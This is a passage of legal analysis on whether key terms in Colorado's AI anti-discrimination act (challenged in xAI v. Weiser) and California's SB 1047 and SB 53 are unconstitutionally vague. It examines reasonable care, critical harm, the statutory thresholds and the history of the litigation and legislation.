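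The ratio can also mislead when the numbers are small. If the system had passed 6 of 10 applicants from one group and 4 of 10 from the other, the ratio would be 0.67, worse than 0.70, but a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. With 100 applicants in each group, the gap of 18 percentage points is about two and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Even a gap that isn't due to chance may be lawful. Under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A screen for welders that tests knowledge of welding might qualify, unless the employer had refused a less discriminatory alternative. Congress wrote this defence into the statute in 1991, so it would remain even if an agency withdrew the four-fifths guideline.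 Most of the uncertainty an employer faces under the Colorado act therefore already existed under Title VII.

The developer had a harder problem. It may sell the same system to hundreds of employers without knowing who applies to them or what their jobs require, so it often cannot tell whether a disparity is justified. It still had to take care to guard against the foreseeable risk that some customers would get unlawful results. xAI's argument that a developer cannot know when it has rebalanced a model enough comes close to this point, and is probably the best argument in its vagueness claim.

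The act limited the developer's duty to risks from "intended and contracted uses". xAI's consumer terms forbid using its chatbot for high-stakes employment decisions, so the company could argue that such use was neither intended nor contracted. Its terms for business customers contain no express ban of that kind, so xAI would have had to decide how much testing to do for those customers and what to warn them about. Manufacturers of other products face similar choices under negligence law, but they have more court rulings to guide them.

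### Which systems did the act cover?

xAI argues that the definition of "substantial factor" is "so amorphous it encompasses virtually all uses of AI systems". This mixes two objections. A law that covers virtually all uses may be too broad, but its scope is clear, and in *Hoffman Estates* Marshall treated breadth and vagueness as different problems.

xAI also states in its complaint that Grok is a high-risk system and that xAI is a developer. It had to say something like this, because a company that a law does not affect usually cannot sue over it. But that admission brings *Humanitarian Law Project* into play, because on xAI's own account the act plainly covers it. A judge would therefore have good reason to reject xAI's objection about coverage. The company could still argue that it did not know what the act required of the systems that were covered.

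Other companies had more reason to wonder whether the act covered them. A recruiter might read an AI summary of each application, then read the application itself and make up her own mind. The summary could alter the outcome, but if she gave it almost no weight, it is unclear whether she used it "as a basis" for her decision.

The act's exemptions did little to clarify which systems it covered. Calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and some chatbots were exempt unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. That was already the test for every other AI system, so a company could learn very little from the list. A separate exemption for systems intended to "perform a narrow procedural task" was more useful. It would probably have covered software that sorts applications by date, though the act did not specify how narrow a task had to be.

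### Reasonable care and the attorney general's power

xAI spends only one sentence of its vagueness claim on the main duty, calling "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" "undefined and uncertain". A court is unlikely to accept that without more. Reasonable care is among the most familiar standards in the common law, and the Supreme Court itself used a similar one in the sugar case. It is fair to object that judges know more about careful driving than about careful model training, but xAI does not develop this argument.

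The act also gave developers more guidance than the phrase "reasonable care" alone. If a developer complied with its section of the act and with any rules the attorney general made, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The drafting was clumsy because that section included the duty of reasonable care itself, so, read literally, a developer had to use reasonable care to earn the presumption that it had done so. A court would probably read the condition to mean the section's other duties, such as giving customers documentation about a system's data, testing and risks. Even then, the presumption was weaker than a safe harbour, because the act did not say what evidence would overcome it.

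A company could also defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed a violation through testing, internal review or user feedback, and that it otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The company bore the burden of proving both.

The attorney general could have made rules to clarify the act's terms, and under *Hoffman Estates*, that kind of power weighs in a law's favour. But the act didn't require him to make rules, and none were final when xAI sued. xAI argues that the power is part of the problem, because one official both interprets the act and decides whom to pursue, and so could use the act against "his political opponents".

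That concern does not show that the act was vague. A single enforcer who publishes rules may be easier to predict than many prosecutors and private plaintiffs, who may each read the act differently. The danger is greater if the enforcer leaves the standards unwritten and decides case by case. xAI sued before the act took effect, so it could only predict that the enforcer would do this.

### The disclosure duties

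The act required developers to give their customers "high-level summaries" of the type of data used in training and a "general statement" about a system's foreseeable uses and known "harmful or inappropriate" uses. xAI asks how high-level the summaries had to be and how general the statement had to be. The AB 2013 ruling, which concerned nearly the same phrase, gives Colorado only limited support because the California judge relied on a list of topics, and Colorado's act had no such list for its data summaries.

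Another of xAI's objections depends on an incomplete quotation. The act required a developer to notify the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days of receiving a "credible report" from a deployer that the developer's system had caused algorithmic discrimination. In its complaint, xAI omits the words "from a deployer" and asks whether a single consumer's report would be enough and, if not, how many it would take. A consumer's report to xAI would not have triggered the deadline under this provision, though xAI could still ask what makes a deployer's report credible.

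### Critics who objected to the policy

According to xAI, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 "with reservations", partly because it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". Attorney General Phil Weiser, the defendant in xAI's case, said in August 2025 that the bill was "really problematic" and needed fixing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that the act would hold back innovation.

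These statements are awkward for the state, but they do not support the vagueness claim. The passages that xAI quotes concern the act's cost, its effect on innovation and its treatment of unintentional discrimination, not whether a company can tell what the act requires. In his executive order of December 2025, President Trump raised a different objection, that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes. Making that objection requires at least some idea of what the act demands.

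### How the case stalled

The federal government joined the case on 24 April, 15 days after xAI filed it. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination intended to promote diversity. It did not announce a vagueness claim of its own.

However, uncertainty was part of the government's argument. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a summary and docket of the case, quotes the government as saying that deployers would have to correct their systems "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". The government said that deployers facing possible liability would adjust their systems to remove every demographic disparity, including lawful ones. In the hiring example, the employer might raise the second group's pass rate without checking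 whether the original screen was justified. Vagueness cases raise a similar concern about excessive caution, but the government used it to argue that the act encouraged discrimination.

Chief Judge Daniel Domenico allowed the government to join on the day it asked. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement at the parties' joint request. *Minute Order* (2026) barred Weiser from opening an investigation or enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Chung gave practical reasons, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and did not address whether the act was vague.

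The order gives xAI 28 days to ask for the injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The period runs from the "final adoption of rulemaking" for the 2024 act "or any legislation" that replaces it. This more naturally means that the 28 days start when the attorney general adopts final rules under whichever law is in force, though Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) took it to mean that a replacement law would itself start the period. The parties also seem to have read the order as requiring final rules, since the docket of 16 November, six months after the replacement became law, showed neither an injunction request nor an amended complaint.

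### What the replacement changed

Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* (2026), the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. It focuses instead on telling people when automated technology has influenced a decision that went against them. Developers no longer have to decide how much care is enough to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so xAI's strongest vagueness argument does not apply to the new law.

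The question of which systems the law covers remains. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the term "consequential decision" but replaces the "high-risk" system with "covered ADMT", meaning automated decision-making technology that someone uses "to materially influence" such a decision. "Materially influence" therefore helps determine which systems are covered, as "substantial factor" did in the old act. The recruiter who glances at an AI summary before deciding for herself would still have to ask whether it influenced her enough for the law to cover the system.

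This time the law requires the attorney general to make rules on consumers' rights and the disclosures that follow an adverse decision, and lets him make rules on everything else, according to his office (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reports that the draft he proposed in August offered two possible standards for "materially influences", which address when an AI output is more than a minimal factor in a decision and when to presume material influence. A clear rule could settle the recruiter's question before a court has to.

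In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the draft rules' definitions of "materially influence" and "consequential decision" are broader than similar definitions in other privacy and AI laws. It wants the attorney general to narrow them so that they do not reach ordinary business activity. This is a policy argument about the rules, not a claim that the statute is void for vagueness.

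The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the office must adopt the required rules before then. Davis Polk treats the date as conditional on the Attorney General finishing the rules in time. As of 16 November, xAI's complaint in its Colorado case still challenged the 2024 text, not the new law. If xAI continues the case, it will have to explain what is unclear about the new law, which no longer contains the duty of care it sued over.

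## Were "critical harm" and "reasonable care" too vague in California's SB 1047?

No court decided whether these terms were too vague, because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after California's legislature had passed it in August. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly on policy grounds, saying that the bill singled out AI models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of their use. The vagueness question is therefore hypothetical, but it is still useful because the bill applied the old legal standard of reasonable care to a technology with few settled safety practices.

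### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), regulated developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) also became a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would set new operation thresholds, but the cost thresholds would change only with inflation.

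These thresholds were clear, but an earlier draft also covered models of "otherwise similar general capability". The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (May 2024) objected that letting regulators decide what "similar" meant defeated the purpose of a numerical threshold. The legislature later dropped the phrase.

Most of a developer's duties concerned "critical harm", which a covered model or a copy or modified version of it had to have "caused or materially enabled". The bill listed four kinds:

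- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave "precise instructions" for them
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acted with limited human oversight and caused death, serious injury or property loss through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it
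- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity"

The bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. It also required them to write and follow a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated risks. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive".

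Only the attorney general could sue for violations of these duties. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

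### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 let developers avoid some of its rules if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. They had to certify this under penalty of perjury. A later draft required "reasonable assurance" instead. In August, Wiener replaced that phrase with "reasonable care" throughout the bill and removed the perjury penalty, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill.

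The first change, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", made the duty lighter and clearer. The earlier draft said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but did not specify how much certainty developers needed. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that the amendment probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty, because reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent.

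The perjury penalty alarmed the industry. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, complained in April that the bill combined "vague and impractical" requirements with possible criminal liability, and Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned of up to four years in prison. As Brookings pointed out, perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have been a crime. That scienter requirement would have helped the state defend the bill against a vagueness challenge, although an executive could know every test result and still not know whether the results put the model "close" to a hazardous capability.

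Without the perjury clause, the duty of care carried only civil consequences, so a court would probably have started from the milder vagueness test for economic regulation, especially since companies that spend $100 million on training can afford lawyers. The size of the penalties would have counted against the state. So would the absence of a scienter requirement, since the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" did not mention what the developer knew.

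A developer could still have sought the stricter test by arguing that the bill restricted speech. In Techdirt's *SB 1047*, the law professor Jess Miers cited a case in which courts treated encryption code as protected expression. The argument would have suited a company that publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because the bill could have stopped it from publishing them.

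### What the critics meant by "vague"

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, criticised the bill from its introduction to its veto. In February 2024, while at the Hoover Institution, he published *California's Effort to Strangle AI* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In it, he asked how a developer could "reasonably exclude", before training a model, the possibility that it would help someone attack infrastructure whose defences the developer knew nothing about.

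Ball later joined George Mason University's Mercatus Center. In an Orange County Register article that Chamber of Progress quotes, he imagined a hacker who writes his own malicious code but asks a chatbot for a polished email to trick the staff of a wastewater plant. He warned that prosecutors might investigate the chatbot's developer for perjury. The final bill largely avoided this problem because it had no perjury clause, and its cyberattack provision required the model to carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it, neither of which the chatbot does by writing the email.

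After the August amendments, Ball still objected in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* to "murky compliance standards" and to a mandate for safety standards that "simply do not exist". He also argued that users could trick nearly any current model into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, depending on what a court took "precise" to mean.

In October, after the veto, Mercatus fellow Ball said on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare that nobody knew what "materially enabled" meant (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, 2024). Calvin answered that the bill followed ordinary tort law. If a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer's model had not materially enabled the harm. This settles the easy cases, but not one in which a model shortens a criminal's work from six months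 to four. The exclusion for public information raised a similar problem. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the law's "ordinary person" seems to know very little about computers, so it was unclear what that person could be expected to find.

CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper of February 2025, came closest to making a void-for-vagueness argument. It listed "critical harm", "reasonable care" and "covered model" as examples of vagueness or overbreadth, but it did not claim that they violated due process. Some of its complaints were about breadth rather than vagueness. For instance, it said critical harm would include automated phishing campaigns, although a campaign would have to cause enormous damage to qualify. Miers also called reasonable care vague, but her constitutional objection was to restrictions on code. Her article also criticized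 the terms "positive safety determination" and "hazardous capabilities", which the bill's duties no longer included.

CalChamber asked one good question about reasonable care. When is it ever reasonable to release a model if the developer cannot rule out that someone will misuse it to cause a catastrophe?

### Reasonable care without an established practice

Negligence law does not require anyone to eliminate risk. *SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (Rinehart, 2024) discusses a well-known formula under which a person must take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident it would prevent times the resulting loss. Rinehart, then at the American Enterprise Institute, quoted an online commenter who put the loss from an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion and its probability at 10%. On those figures, developers would have to spend up to $10 trillion to prevent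 the catastrophe, which Rinehart considered absurd.

But the formula counts only the risk that a precaution removes. Suppose another month of testing would reduce the chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point. The testing would then be worth up to $5 million, but only up to $500,000 if it reduced the chance by a tenth of a point. A developer might have no idea which estimate is right. That is a serious practical problem, but it is mostly uncertainty about facts and matters of degree, which does not by itself make a law vague under *Fox* and *Nash*.

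Supporters could add that the duty was not new. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* cited the state's existing negligence statute, and Brookings argued that developers already owed reasonable care under that statute. California's highest court had even accepted the phrase in a criminal law. Justice Mosk's opinion in *Williams v. Garcetti* (1993) upheld a statute that required parents to exercise "reasonable care, supervision, protection, and control" over their children. A parent whose failure contributed to a child's delinquency could be guilty of a misdemeanour.

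The best reply is that judges have almost no experience with frontier AI, whereas they have centuries of experience with parents. The Institute for Law & AI, discussing an earlier version of the bill, wrote that "no one knows how to build highly reliable frontier AI systems". On the Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier said that nobody knew which tests would reveal whether a model was dangerous. If reasonable care means doing what careful companies usually do, the first companies in a field have few examples to follow.

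This argument overstates the importance of custom. In negligence law, an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not define it, so a duty of care can exist before the industry has settled practices. Under SB 1047, a developer that released a powerful model without checking whether it could help someone build a biological weapon would have had little excuse. Custom matters more in close cases, such as whether a developer should have tested for three months rather than two.

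The published protocols would have helped with those cases, because once several developers had disclosed their methods, each could have seen whether its own were unusually weak. Ball partly accepted this on the podcast, saying that transparency about safety plans "helps clarify what the reasonable care standard was going to be". In August he had been more worried that the plans were only one thing for a court to consider. He was right that they offered no safe harbour, since a developer could match its competitors and still lose. A company with the first model of its kind might also have no real competitors to match.

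A facial challenge to the duty of care would therefore probably have failed. A developer that followed the best published protocol and the available government guidance would have had a better as-applied claim if the attorney general had penalised it anyway.

### A cyberattack and a false evacuation

The definition of critical harm was clearest where it set a dollar threshold. If a covered model had given a criminal precise instructions for disabling part of California's power grid, and the repairs had cost $510 million, the harm would have been critical because it exceeded $500 million, whether or not a judge found it especially grave. The threshold would have risen with inflation from 2026, and a 3% increase to $515 million would have excluded the same attack, but a developer could have looked up the current figure.

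Damage can be hard to calculate. The Foundation for American Innovation gave the example of a 15-year-old known as MafiaBoy, who knocked Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline in 2000. Estimates of the damage run from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion, and the high figure includes lost business. SB 1047 did not specify whether lost business counted, so it could be unclear whether an attack like this met the bill's dollar threshold.

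Suppose someone uses a model to write false evacuation orders so convincing that a city empties for three days. Nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, but businesses lose $600 million in trade. Only the catch-all could cover this harm, because there was no weapon or cyberattack and a human directed the model throughout. The loss exceeds $500 million but includes no deaths or injuries, so whether it is comparable to the other harms depends on the measure of severity, which the bill did not specify.

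The catch-all was still clearer than AB 2839's ban on content "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate, because a court could compare an alleged harm with the other three kinds of critical harm. Judge Bernal also accepted an incomplete list in the training-data case, although that list concerned facts a developer already had. But the clause the Supreme Court struck down in *Johnson* also followed a list of examples. Unlike the judges in that case, a court applying SB 1047 after a disaster could examine what had actually happened. A developer, however, had to decide before release which unprecedented harms a court might later consider comparable.

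The catch-all in the definition of "critical harm" was probably the part of the bill most open to a vagueness challenge. A California court could have adopted a limiting construction, for example by requiring mass casualties or $500 million of damage for every kind of harm. It could also have struck down the catch-all and left the rest of the definition in place. It would probably not have let the state apply the catch-all to an attack on the grid that caused $490 million of damage, since that would have made the $500 million threshold pointless.

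### What SB 53 changed

California enacted SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's database entry on the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), says large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess those risks, and issue transparency reports. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. The law caps penalties at $1 million.

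A developer therefore no longer has to guess how much care a court will require to prevent a catastrophe. The new definition of the harm is also more exact. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), the thresholds are more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The figure of 50 people replaces the undefined "mass casualties", and the law has no catch-all for comparable harms. The false evacuation would not qualify, because lost trade is not property damage.

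Under SB 53, a developer must still judge how much detail to publish and whether its model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, a phrase not much clearer than "materially enabled". The law forbids false or misleading statements about risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a court may still have to decide what was reasonable. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes a policy complaint from a Chamber of Progress analyst, who called the bill "a compliance minefield without clear standards". It is unclear whether anyone has challenged SB 53 in court for vagueness, but a company that did so would mostly be attacking disclosure duties, as xAI did when it unsuccessfully sought an injunction against California's training-data law.
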